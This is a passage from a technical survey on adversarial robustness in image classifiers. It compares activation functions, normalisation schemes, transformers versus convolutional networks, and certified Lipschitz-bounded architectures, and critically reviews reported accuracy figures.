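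The PGD attack seems to have worked properly on the SiLU network. Accuracy fell from 48.7% after 5 steps to 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200, and reached zero at ε = 16/255. PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, so 42.3% is probably somewhat too high. The later networks of Peng and colleagues, which also use SiLU, kept a large advantage under AutoAttack, but they combined SiLU with several other changes.

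Replacing ReLU with SiLU helped less in a much deeper and wider residual network with larger input images, where robustness rose from 46.3% to 51.2%. This was a gain of 4.9 points, compared with the 9.3 points gained in the smaller network. Still, ResNet-50 with SiLU was more robust than ResNet-152 with ReLU (39.4%), which is three times as deep.

ResNet-50 has 76.8% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so switching to SiLU reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 8.0 points to 7.1. For EfficientNet-L1, a very large network found partly by architecture search, the loss was only 1.9 points (from 84.1% to 82.2%), with 58.6% robust accuracy under PGD. Xie and colleagues trained that network for longer and with more regularisation, so activation functions explain only part of the improvement.

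### Mixed results on CIFAR-10

The advantage of smooth functions is much less consistent on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on this dataset with a one-step attack and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU, a function similar to SiLU, by 0.7. But SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU, and their training errors were 4.1 and 10.6 points higher.

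*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports nearly the opposite ranking. SiLU did best on CIFAR-10, with and without 500,000 extra unlabelled images, but other smooth functions were not reliably better than ReLU, which the paper concludes "remains a good choice". It also notes that Xie and colleagues trained against weak attacks, where smoother gradients should help most.

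The conflict may arise because a fixed curve suits some networks better than others. Near zero, SiLU is almost a straight line with slope ½, giving about 0.053 for an input of 0.1 and −0.048 for −0.1. For inputs of ±10, it is almost identical to ReLU. How nonlinear a unit's response is therefore depends on the size of its inputs, which can vary with the architecture, the data and training settings such as weight decay. Xie and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 on ImageNet, while 0.0005 is common on CIFAR-10.

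Results with trainable curves fit this explanation. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, let training choose the curvature. They began by varying the shape of the activation in ordinarily trained networks and testing these with weak attacks. Two properties helped: positive outputs for negative inputs, and a sharp but finite bend near zero. They combined the two in a function called PSSiLU:

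$$\mathrm{PSSiLU}(x) = \frac{x\,(\sigma(\alpha x) - \beta)}{1-\beta}$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, α sets the sharpness of the bend, and β sets the output for negative inputs. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, an input of −2 gives about 0.52, where ReLU would give 0. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged. All layers share the same α and β, so PSSiLU adds only two parameters to the network.

These are the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for a WRN-28-10 with PGD training and 6 million generated images:

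| Activation | Fixed shape | Trainable shape |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 49.14% | 60.94% |
| SiLU | 55.10% | 60.37% |
| ReLU | 59.27% | – |
| PSSiLU | – | 61.96% |

Smoothness alone is not enough to improve robustness, since softplus and SiLU with fixed shapes were 10.1 and 4.2 points less robust than ReLU. With trainable curvature, both were more robust than ReLU. PSSiLU gained 2.7 points over ReLU on this network and 4.5 on ResNet-18. The differences among the three trainable functions are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

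A gain of 2.7 points is large for two parameters, but on RobustBench the same architecture gained more from additional generated images.

### What batch normalisation computes

Batch normalisation handles each channel separately. In a batch of 128 images with an 8 × 8 feature map, a channel has 8,192 values. The layer calculates their mean μ and variance σ², then transforms each value x:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\kappa}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x} + b$$

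The small constant κ prevents division by zero. The scale γ and shift b are learned parameters. At test time the layer normally uses running averages of μ and σ² stored during training, so an image's output doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

When a batch normalisation layer uses stored averages, it applies a linear function (plus a constant) to each channel, with Lipschitz constant |γ|/√(σ² + κ). If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.1 and γ = 1, this constant is about 10, so a perturbation of 0.05 in the channel grows to about 0.5. The layer therefore amplifies changes in channels that vary little, whether the changes come from the image or from an attacker. Later weights can shrink the signal, so a large slope in one layer does not by itself make the network fragile.

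Adversarial training creates a further problem for normalisation because clean and perturbed images can have different means and variances. An attacker chooses changes that add up across a filter, as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, which can push many values of a channel in the same direction. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2 on perturbed ones. PGD training uses only perturbed images, so the layer stores their mean and standard deviation. After normalisation, clean test images then have mean −0.42 and standard deviation 0.83 instead of 0 and 1. If training mixes equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, the clean ones average −0.22 and the perturbed ones +0.22, so the layer centres neither group.

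The size of this mismatch depends on the network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* compares the average size of the activations after the last block of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and finds similar distributions for clean and perturbed images. This comparison could miss shifts in individual channels or earlier layers, but it suggests that adversarial training removes some of the difference that separate normalisation is meant to handle.

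### Growth through many layers

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that batch normalisation can make a deep network extremely sensitive even when no weight matrix enlarges its input. For a network with m layers, they showed that there are weights for which

$$\mathrm{Lip}(F_m) \ge C e^{am}$$

where C and a are positive constants. The weight matrices in the proof only rotate or reflect the signal, and there is no activation function, so the growth must come from normalisation.

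The proof compares two almost identical input batches, each written as a matrix with one row per example. One channel of the first matrix is an exact combination of the others, and the second matrix adds a tiny perturbation that breaks this dependence. At each layer, the weights rotate the channels so that the subsequent normalisation enlarges the difference. If the difference grew by a factor of 1.5 per layer, it would be about 3,300 times as large after 20 layers. Soleymani and colleagues also added a linear classifier to the network and showed that the perturbation changes the predicted label.

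The ratio of output change to input change grew exponentially for pairs of inputs constructed to show the worst case, but stayed nearly flat for random pairs. The proof also assumes that each batch is normalised by its own statistics. A deployed network normally uses stored averages, which an attacker cannot change, so the theorem describes training better than a test-time attack.

Their experiments on images test a prediction from the proof. CIFAR-10 images are close to low-rank, meaning a few patterns of rows and columns account for most of each image. Noise that introduces new patterns should therefore do more harm than noise that only changes the strength of existing ones. In a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, independent pixel noise did lower accuracy more than noise of equal energy restricted to existing patterns.

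Adding the same random offset to every row, or to every column, was also more harmful than the restricted noise, even though it often left the image's rank nearly unchanged or reduced it. An increase in rank therefore cannot be the whole explanation. These tests all use random noise, which is much weaker than a worst-case attack because an attacker searches for the most harmful direction. A network can tolerate a lot of random noise and still have zero accuracy under PGD.

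### Splitting or removing normalisation

AdvProp, a 2019 training method, handles the mismatch between clean and adversarial image statistics by using separate batch-normalisation layers for each type of image. Both types share the same convolutional weights, and at test time the network uses only the clean normalisation layers. AdvProp is designed to raise clean accuracy by using adversarial examples as extra training data, so good results from it are not evidence of robustness to white-box attacks.

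Splitting the normalisation layers also means choosing which set to use at test time, without knowing whether an image has been attacked. The clean layers were not trained on perturbed images, and the other layers again normalise clean images with the wrong mean and variance. Some networks switch between modes at test time, but an adaptive attack then has to target the switch too.

Removing normalisation avoids this choice. Galloway and colleagues argued in 2019 that batch normalisation is a cause of adversarial vulnerability, and in 2022 Haotao Wang and colleagues proposed adversarial training without it. Soleymani and colleagues compared matched networks with and without batch normalisation on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The normalised networks often stayed accurate under very weak noise but lost accuracy abruptly as it increased, while the others declined more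 gradually. This is mild evidence for removal, since the datasets are easy and noise is a weak test.

### Shrinking the estimates

Another option keeps batch normalisation but estimates its means and variances differently. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri, 2025) uses James–Stein shrinkage, a statistical method that estimates many quantities at once by pulling the estimates towards a common value. This makes each estimate slightly biased but can reduce their total squared error. The paper's method pulls the channel means towards zero and increases each channel's variance by a small multiple of the geometric mean of all the channels' variances. The larger variances give the layer a smaller slope.

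They report large gains for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 64 and no adversarial training:

| Normalisation | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.7% | 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.0% |
| Shrinkage of the mean only | 80.6% | 26.82% | 13.65% | 2.01% |
| Shrinkage of mean and variance | 80.78% | 43.29% | 32.05% | 8.44% |

A smaller slope is unlikely to be the reason. The added multiple is at most about 4/n, where n is the number of values per channel. For 64 images and an 8 × 8 feature map, n is 4,096. If all channels have the same variance, the estimate rises by about 0.07% and the slope falls by half that. Only channels with far less variance than the rest would change noticeably.

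The last column is another warning sign, because PGD fails on 8.44% of the images even at a limit of 0.3. That limit lets the attacker change every colour value by 76 steps out of 255, nearly ten times the usual limit. Xie and colleagues' adversarially trained network had no accuracy left at a limit of 16 steps, though that was on ImageNet. Shrinkage may therefore be obstructing the attack instead of stabilising the decisions. The new layers may also be normalising test images by the statistics of their own batch, which would partly cancel a perturbation that shifts the whole batch.

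The theory does not establish robustness to PGD, because Ivolgina and colleagues model an attack as zero-mean random noise that is independent of the data, whereas PGD chooses its perturbation for each image. Their proof for the means also misapplies Jensen's inequality. It assumes that the average of 1/W² is at most 1 divided by the average of W², where W is the squared length of the observed vector, but the inequality shows that it is at least that large. The result may still hold for small perturbations. Without tests using AutoAttack and a transfer attack from the standard network, the 32.05% is not good evidence of robustness.

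### Rescaling activations

The activation amplification and attenuation module (A3) leaves the normalisation layers alone and rescales the channels after the network's last block. It averages each channel over the image, and a small linear layer uses these averages to choose a subset of channels, called the mask. The module then computes

$$f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

where s₁ is the total size of all activations and s₂ is the total for the masked channels. It multiplies the masked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ = 1,000 and s₂ = 100, then f = 0.67, so the masked channels shrink to a third of their size and the others to two-thirds.

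During training, the module also produces an amplified version, with factors of 1 + f and 2 − f. One added loss penalises the network when the attenuated version has a higher error on perturbed images than the amplified version. Another pulls the attenuated class scores for clean and perturbed images together and pushes them away from the amplified scores. The mask is a smooth function of the activations, to avoid the jumps that made gradient attacks fail on k-Winners-Take-All.

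With PGD training on CIFAR-10, A3 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD by 9.5 points, but its accuracy under AutoAttack by only 3.0. The most informative test trains the network with the module and then switches it off:

| ResNet-18 | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off for testing | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
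| Trained with A3, module on for testing | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Switching on the A3 module at test time adds 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, and it lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points. At test time, then, the module mainly hinders PGD. About four-fifths of the AutoAttack gain remains with the module off, so that part must come from how the module and its losses change training. For this network, discarding A3 after training looks like the better choice, since accuracy under AutoAttack still rises by 2.4 points without any loss of clean accuracy.

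CAS and CIFS, two older modules in the same comparison, suppress channels that seem to carry the perturbation. They raised 20-step PGD accuracy by 0.9 and 2.2 points respectively, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, the stronger test, by 0.9 and 0.6 points, so testing with PGD alone would have made them look beneficial.

A3's own gains under AutoAttack extend to other settings. On a WRN-34-10 with PGD training, robust accuracy rose from 48.18% to 51.62% and clean accuracy fell from 87.57% to 86.64%. With TRADES, the same architecture's robust accuracy rose from 49.33% to 51.41% and its clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. On CIFAR-100 with PGD training, the WRN-34-10 gained 4.0 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy. These gains are useful if they persist under an adaptive attack. An easy one to try would be to compute perturbations with the module off and apply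 them with it on.

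## Transformers and modernised convolutional networks

Vision transformers use GELU, a smooth activation function, while older convolutional networks use ReLU. On ImageNet, this difference alone can change robust accuracy by nine points, so early comparisons of the two kinds of network were misleading.

### Patches, attention and stems

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image becomes a 14 × 14 grid, and each patch contains 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds another vector that encodes the patch's position.

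The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, where they exchange information by self-attention. Each token i produces a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all by learned linear maps. The output for token i is a weighted average of every token's value:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{m}}}{\sum_l e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{m}}}$$

Here m is the number of entries in the query. If an image had only three patches, with scores qᵢ·kⱼ/√m of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Attention can link opposite corners of the image in the first block, whereas a 3 × 3 convolution combines only neighbouring positions.

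The original design has a patch stem, which turns each patch into a token separately and shrinks each side of the image sixteenfold in one step. Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, replaced it with a convolutional stem, a short stack of overlapping 3 × 3 convolutions that halve each side in steps, from 224 pixels to 112, 56, 28 and 14. They removed one transformer block to keep the computation equal. With ordinary training, the new stem made the network learn faster and raised its ImageNet accuracy by one to two points. It also let the network train well with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whereas transformers with a patch stem usually need an optimiser such as AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight.

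Convolutional networks have in turn borrowed from transformers. ConvNeXt is a residual network with GELU activations, larger filters, a stem that splits the image into 4 × 4 patches, and layer normalisation, which uses the statistics of a single image instead of a batch.

### The early dispute

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) compared publicly available networks and found transformers more robust than convolutional networks to small perturbations. The paper attributed this to transformers relying less on high-frequency patterns (fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel). *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) found the same on 1,000 ImageNet images. According to *MIMIR* (2023), however, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found residual networks more robust than transformers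 of the same size under FGSM, but less robust under PGD.

The networks in these comparisons differed in size and training data as well as design. Shao and colleagues' standard transformers had 49 to 304 million weights and were first trained on 14 million images, while most of the convolutional networks were smaller and were trained only on ImageNet. Shao and colleagues defended using different training recipes on the ground that a shared one might suit one kind of network better. That concern is reasonable, but testing each network with its own recipe can't show how much of the difference in robustness comes from attention.

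*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei et al., 2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, after training both for 100 epochs (passes over the training data). With ordinary training, DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 had 17.8%, with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one colour step. At the usual limit of 4/255, both had 0%.

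After adversarial training, ResNet-50 had 26.41% robust accuracy and DeiT-S had 35.50%. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU with GELU raised its robust accuracy to 35.51%, matching DeiT-S. Using DeiT-S's optimiser and heavy image augmentation did not help ResNet-50 and sometimes made its training collapse.

A similar gap appeared when the attacker could cover up to 10% of the image with textured patches. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 19.7%. But ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when Bai and colleagues trained it with two of the transformer's augmentations, one of which pastes pieces of other images into a training image. *Patch-Fool* (2022) also challenges the idea that transformers are inherently robust, and proposes attacks that exploit how they pass information between patches.

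### A lighter recipe for transformers

A good architecture can perform poorly because of its training recipe. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) started from XCiT-S12, a transformer whose attention compares feature channels instead of patches. XCiT-S12 was more accurate than ResNet-50 with ordinary training, but it reached only 28.70% robust accuracy on ImageNet when trained adversarially with the usual transformer recipe.

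That recipe blends pairs of images, pastes parts of one into another, distorts colours and shapes, and blanks out rectangles. After testing all 16 combinations of these augmentations on 100 ImageNet classes, Debenedetti and colleagues dropped all four and kept only basic cropping, flipping and colour changes. They also raised the attack limit gradually over the first ten epochs and increased weight decay tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5. These are the results on the full dataset at ε = 4/255:

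| XCiT-S12, each row adding to the one before | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| Gradual increase of ε | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| Basic augmentation only | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| Larger weight decay | 72.34% | 41.78% |

The attacks seem to have worked properly. Of the 2,345 images still classified correctly after both APGD attacks, FAB found an adversarial example for one and Square Attack for none. Robust accuracy also fell steadily to about zero as ε rose to 16/255.

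The lighter recipe also raised DeiT-S from 32.70% to 37.90%. ConvNeXt-T, the smallest standard ConvNeXt, failed to train with the old recipe but reached 44.44% with the lighter one, more than XCiT-S12. The recipe was developed for transformers, but this convolutional network gained at least as much from it as they did.

To explain the improvement, Debenedetti and colleagues measured how close a one-step PGD attack comes to a 200-step one during training. For example, if one step raises the loss to 1.8 and 200 steps raise it to 2.0, the one-step attack falls short by 10%. The shortfall was smaller for XCiT with the new recipe than for ResNet-50 with GELU, and very large for XCiT with the old recipe. They concluded that the better-trained networks had learned from stronger attacks.

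This may be only part of the explanation, since a smoother network would be both easier to attack in one step and more robust. Attack strength mattered for the largest version, XCiT-L12, whose robust accuracy rose from 43.78% to 47.60% with two attack steps instead of one.

Using a larger transformer did not reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. Compared with ordinary training of the same network for 100 epochs, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 8.0 points for XCiT-S12, 7.7 for the medium version and 8.9 for the large one.

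### Stem and recipe on ImageNet

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested the stem and the recipe together. Their convolutional stem for ConvNeXt has just two 3 × 3 convolutions, each of which halves the image. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, after adversarial training with two attack steps:

| Training, each row adding to the one before | ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S, patch stem | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
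|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The changes in training added 11.5 to 13.7 points, far more than the convolutional stem, which added at most 1 point to ConvNeXt-T and 2.6 to 5.2 points to ViT-S. The stem's larger gains may partly reflect extra training. No ordinarily trained networks with the new stem were available, so Singh and colleagues attached it to existing ones and trained them for another 100 epochs. In the first row, which avoids this problem, the stem added 0.5 points to ConvNeXt-T and 2.6 to ViT-S.

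Heavy augmentation improved ConvNeXt-T by about 5 points, contrary to the advice of Debenedetti and colleagues. The starting weights probably explain the conflict, because in both studies ConvNeXt-T failed to train with heavy augmentation from random weights. ViT-S gained nothing from heavy augmentation in 50 epochs but 4 to 5 points in 300. This comparison had no 300-epoch run with basic augmentation, so the longer training alone might explain the gain.

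ConvNeXt-T with its convolutional stem, trained with three attack steps, reached 72.70% clean accuracy and 50.16% robust accuracy. It has 28.6 million weights, yet it is more robust than the residual network of Peng and colleagues, which has 104 million weights and 48.92% robust accuracy.

Its 5.8-point lead over the ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti and colleagues is less impressive because its adversarial training took about five times as much computation. A run that used less computation isolates the effect of the recipe better. With one attack step and 50 epochs, compared with Debenedetti and colleagues' 110, the network still reached 46.4%, 2 points more than theirs. The 50 epochs do not include the ordinary training that came first.

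### Attacks that training did not include

Singh and colleagues also tested their networks against ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 2 and ℓ1 attacks with a limit of 75. The ℓ1 limit applies to the sum of all the changes, so an attacker could change 75 colour values by their full range and leave the other 150,000 or so unchanged. Training against an ℓ∞ attack, which changes every value slightly, gives a network little direct exposure to such large, concentrated changes.

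From a random start, the convolutional stem raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% under ℓ2 attacks and from 8.8% to 18.6% under ℓ1 attacks, but hardly changed its ℓ∞ accuracy. It also raised the fully trained ViT-S's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 37.5% to 50.4%. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem has this effect.

The training recipe also affects this kind of robustness, though not always in the same direction as ℓ∞ robustness. Debenedetti and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T, trained with light augmentation and an ordinary patch stem, kept 45.3% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack. Singh and colleagues' fully trained version with a patch stem kept only 38.0%, although its ℓ∞ robustness was 4 points higher.

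Shao and colleagues reported that convolutional blocks made transformers less robust, but they tested networks without adversarial training. Such networks may use convolutions to pick up fine detail that is easily disrupted, which adversarial training would discourage. A convolutional stem also does not improve every kind of robustness. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), a convolutional stem raised the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained ViT-S but helped less than a patch stem on images unlike the training set.

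### The leading ImageNet networks

Among larger networks, the choice between attention and convolution makes little difference to ℓ∞ robustness. With convolutional stems and 250 epochs of two-step adversarial training, ConvNeXt-B reached 56.14% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and ViT-B reached 54.66%. ViT-B was more robust under ℓ2 attacks, with 56.3% against ConvNeXt-B's 49.1%. Another team's Swin-B, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, reached 56.16% under ℓ∞ attacks, correctly classifying one more test image than ConvNeXt-B.

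Enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 pixels a side raised ConvNeXt-B to 76.9% clean and 57.3% robust accuracy without further training. This is surprising because the attacker then has 31% more pixel values to change.

The best networks that Wang re-tested in 2026 were only slightly more robust. One by Xu and colleagues had 78.5% clean and 58.3% robust accuracy, and a MeanSparse network had 58.5% robust accuracy. The 0.2-point difference is well within chance for a test on 5,000 images, and masked gradients may still be inflating MeanSparse's score.

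Wang's distance-based layer raised the robust accuracy of Xu and colleagues' network to 60.6% and lowered its clean accuracy by half a percentage point. This gain, like the one on CIFAR-10, needs a stronger test. The MeanSparse Swin-L's 62.12% is also in doubt, so the best well-supported figure is still about 58%.

### Transformers on CIFAR-10

Transformers had low robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 until researchers trained them on more data. Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT-S12 reached 39.49% robust accuracy when trained from scratch, 47.88% with generated images, and 56.14% after adversarial pre-training on ImageNet. A WRN-28-10 also pre-trained on ImageNet, at reduced resolution, reached 54.92%.

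In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) used TRADES to train two ordinary vision transformers, ViT-B/2 and the larger ViT-L/2, on the same 50 million generated images used to train the best standard WRN-70-16. The 2 in each name refers to the patch size of 2 × 2 pixels. The last column below estimates training computation relative to WRN-70-16, based on the number of epochs, the published operations per image for ViT-B/2 and the measured training speeds of the two transformers.

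| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack | Estimated computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 1 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 0.6 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 9 |

The best transformer is 4.3 points more robust than WRN-70-16. At equal epochs, the larger transformer leads by only 1.5 points, and the other 2.8 come from training it five times as long. The comparison doesn't include a WRN-70-16 trained for 10,000 epochs, so the table can't show how much it would have gained from the longer training.

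ViT-B/2 provides the clearest evidence for vision transformers. It beat WRN-70-16 by 0.6 points in robust accuracy and 1.1 points in clean accuracy, with a third of the weights and little more than half the computation. The robust gain is only 62 test images and might be chance, but matching WRN-70-16 with far fewer weights and less computation is still useful.

Part of the gain in clean accuracy comes from lowering the TRADES weight β, which caused almost no loss of robustness. At β = 5, which had worked best for WideResNets, ViT-B/2 had 93.39% clean and 70.98% robust accuracy, almost the same as WRN-70-16. Lowering β to 3 gave the figures in the table, and at β = 2 clean accuracy rose to 95.21% while robust accuracy was still 71.22%. Wu and colleagues compared the settings by test accuracy, which may slightly overstate the accuracy of the one they chose. Label smoothing, which softens the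 training labels, made little difference at any strength from 0.1 to 0.4.

The data mattered far more than these settings. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different shares of generated images and tested it with 40 steps of PGD:

| Share of generated images | Clean | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
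| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

They concluded that 90% is best for transformers, compared with 80% for WideResNets, but the results at 80%, 90% and 100% differ by at most 25 test images. They used 80% in their main experiments.

The optimiser was just as important for the transformer. Wu and colleagues used Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount and takes only the direction from the gradients. ViT-B/2 reached 94.35% clean accuracy with Lion but only 75.06% with SGD, and they give no AutoAttack result for the SGD run. WRN-28-10 had almost the same robust accuracy with SGD (67.31%) as with Lion (67.42%), so Lion does not explain the transformer's advantage over WideResNets. However, the transformer's SGD run used a learning rate chosen for WideResNets, and ViT-B/2 has a patch stem, so better tuning or a convolutional stem might well have made SGD work.

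On CIFAR-100, the transformer improved clean accuracy more than robustness. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 had 77.92% clean and 42.74% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.67% for WRN-70-16. ViT-L/2 reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy after 6,000 epochs.

WRN-94-16 is a fairer comparison for ViT-L/2, the transformer trained for 10,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, because it trained for about as long. It has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. ViT-L/2 is 2.1 points more accurate and 1.3 points more robust, even though it has fewer weights and trained on 50 million generated images instead of 300 million higher-quality ones. The transformer therefore probably has a real advantage, but the evidence is limited to one run of each network and Wu and colleagues' own AutoAttack test.

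The accuracy cost of ViT-L/2 is unknown, because Wu and colleagues did not give the same network ordinary training on the same generated images.

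## Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a network with a known Lipschitz constant also has a provable lower bound. The constant limits how fast the class scores can change, so if the top class has a clear lead, no perturbation below a certain size can change the predicted class. This guarantee is called a certificate. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate covering the chosen radius.

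### From layers to a certificate

If a layer has Lipschitz constant L₁, its output changes by at most L₁ times the change in its input. A next layer with constant L₂ multiplies that change by at most L₂, so the two layers together have a constant of at most L₁L₂. With constants of 3 and 2, for instance, a perturbation of length 0.1 grows to at most 0.3 after the first layer and 0.6 after the second. Under the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, so the product of all the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

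The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be much higher than the constant of the whole network. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, the product is 100. But the two layers together leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) found tighter bounds by solving an optimisation problem over matrices. A tighter bound doesn't make an ordinary network smoother, though, so its certificates may still be tiny. The alternative is to design the layers so that the product is small and reasonably close to the true constant.

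To derive the certificate, suppose a network has constant L and its top score leads the runner-up by m. A perturbation δ moves the whole vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖. The lead shrinks fastest if the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, L‖δ‖/√2 each, which reduces the lead by √2·L‖δ‖. The label therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

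For L = 1 and m = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.354, or about 90/255. Papers usually report certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. This image counts as certified at the first two radii but not the third. A certificate at 36/255 (0.141) needs a lead of 0.2.

The top class's lead over the runner-up is a poor measure of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is also known. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet had a lead of 10.2, which vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while the 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24. They also point out that a certificate shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

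### Keeping every layer at 1

The simplest method divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. If a matrix scales some directions by 2 and others by 0.2, the division leaves factors of 1 and 0.1, and several such layers remove much of the signal. Most designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, obtained orthogonal matrices from unconstrained weights M:

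$$A = M - M^\top, \qquad Q = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$$

For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), then Q has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn. Q stays orthogonal however training changes M. For convolutions, the layer first applies a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image edges into a separate small matrix multiplication at each spatial frequency. Applying the formula to each of these matrices makes the whole convolution orthogonal.

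The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) has a constant of at most 1 without being exactly orthogonal. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derived it from a matrix condition of the type used in semidefinite programming (SDP), which also covers spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers. The layer computes

$$f(x) = x - 2W D^{-1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$$

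where D is a diagonal matrix computed from the sizes of the entries of WᵀW. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, D is 1 and the layer returns x − 2·ReLU(x), which is −|x|. ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so the layer's slope is between 1 and −1. In higher dimensions, D scales the correction so that the same limit holds in every direction.

Ordinary residual blocks are a poor fit for this approach. If the correction in a block has Lipschitz constant 1, adding the shortcut raises the block's bound to 2, and 20 such blocks together have a bound of about a million. LiResNet, the network introduced in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), makes the correction linear and applies the nonlinearity after the sum. The linear part of the block is then x + Wx = (I + W)x, and its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of I + W. If W = −0.5I, for example, this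 norm is 0.5, while bounding the two terms separately gives 1.5. LiResNet estimates the constants during training and penalises their product, rather than fixing each one at 1.

BRONet, by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, builds its orthogonal matrices from reflections:

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

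If V is the single column (1, 0), W turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4), which has the same length. V usually has at most half as many columns as rows, which reduces the computation. The formula needs no iterative approximation. A single such layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but a stack of them performs about as well as other orthogonal layers. BRONet's earliest layers are not orthogonal, and training only penalises their Lipschitz constants, as in LiResNet.

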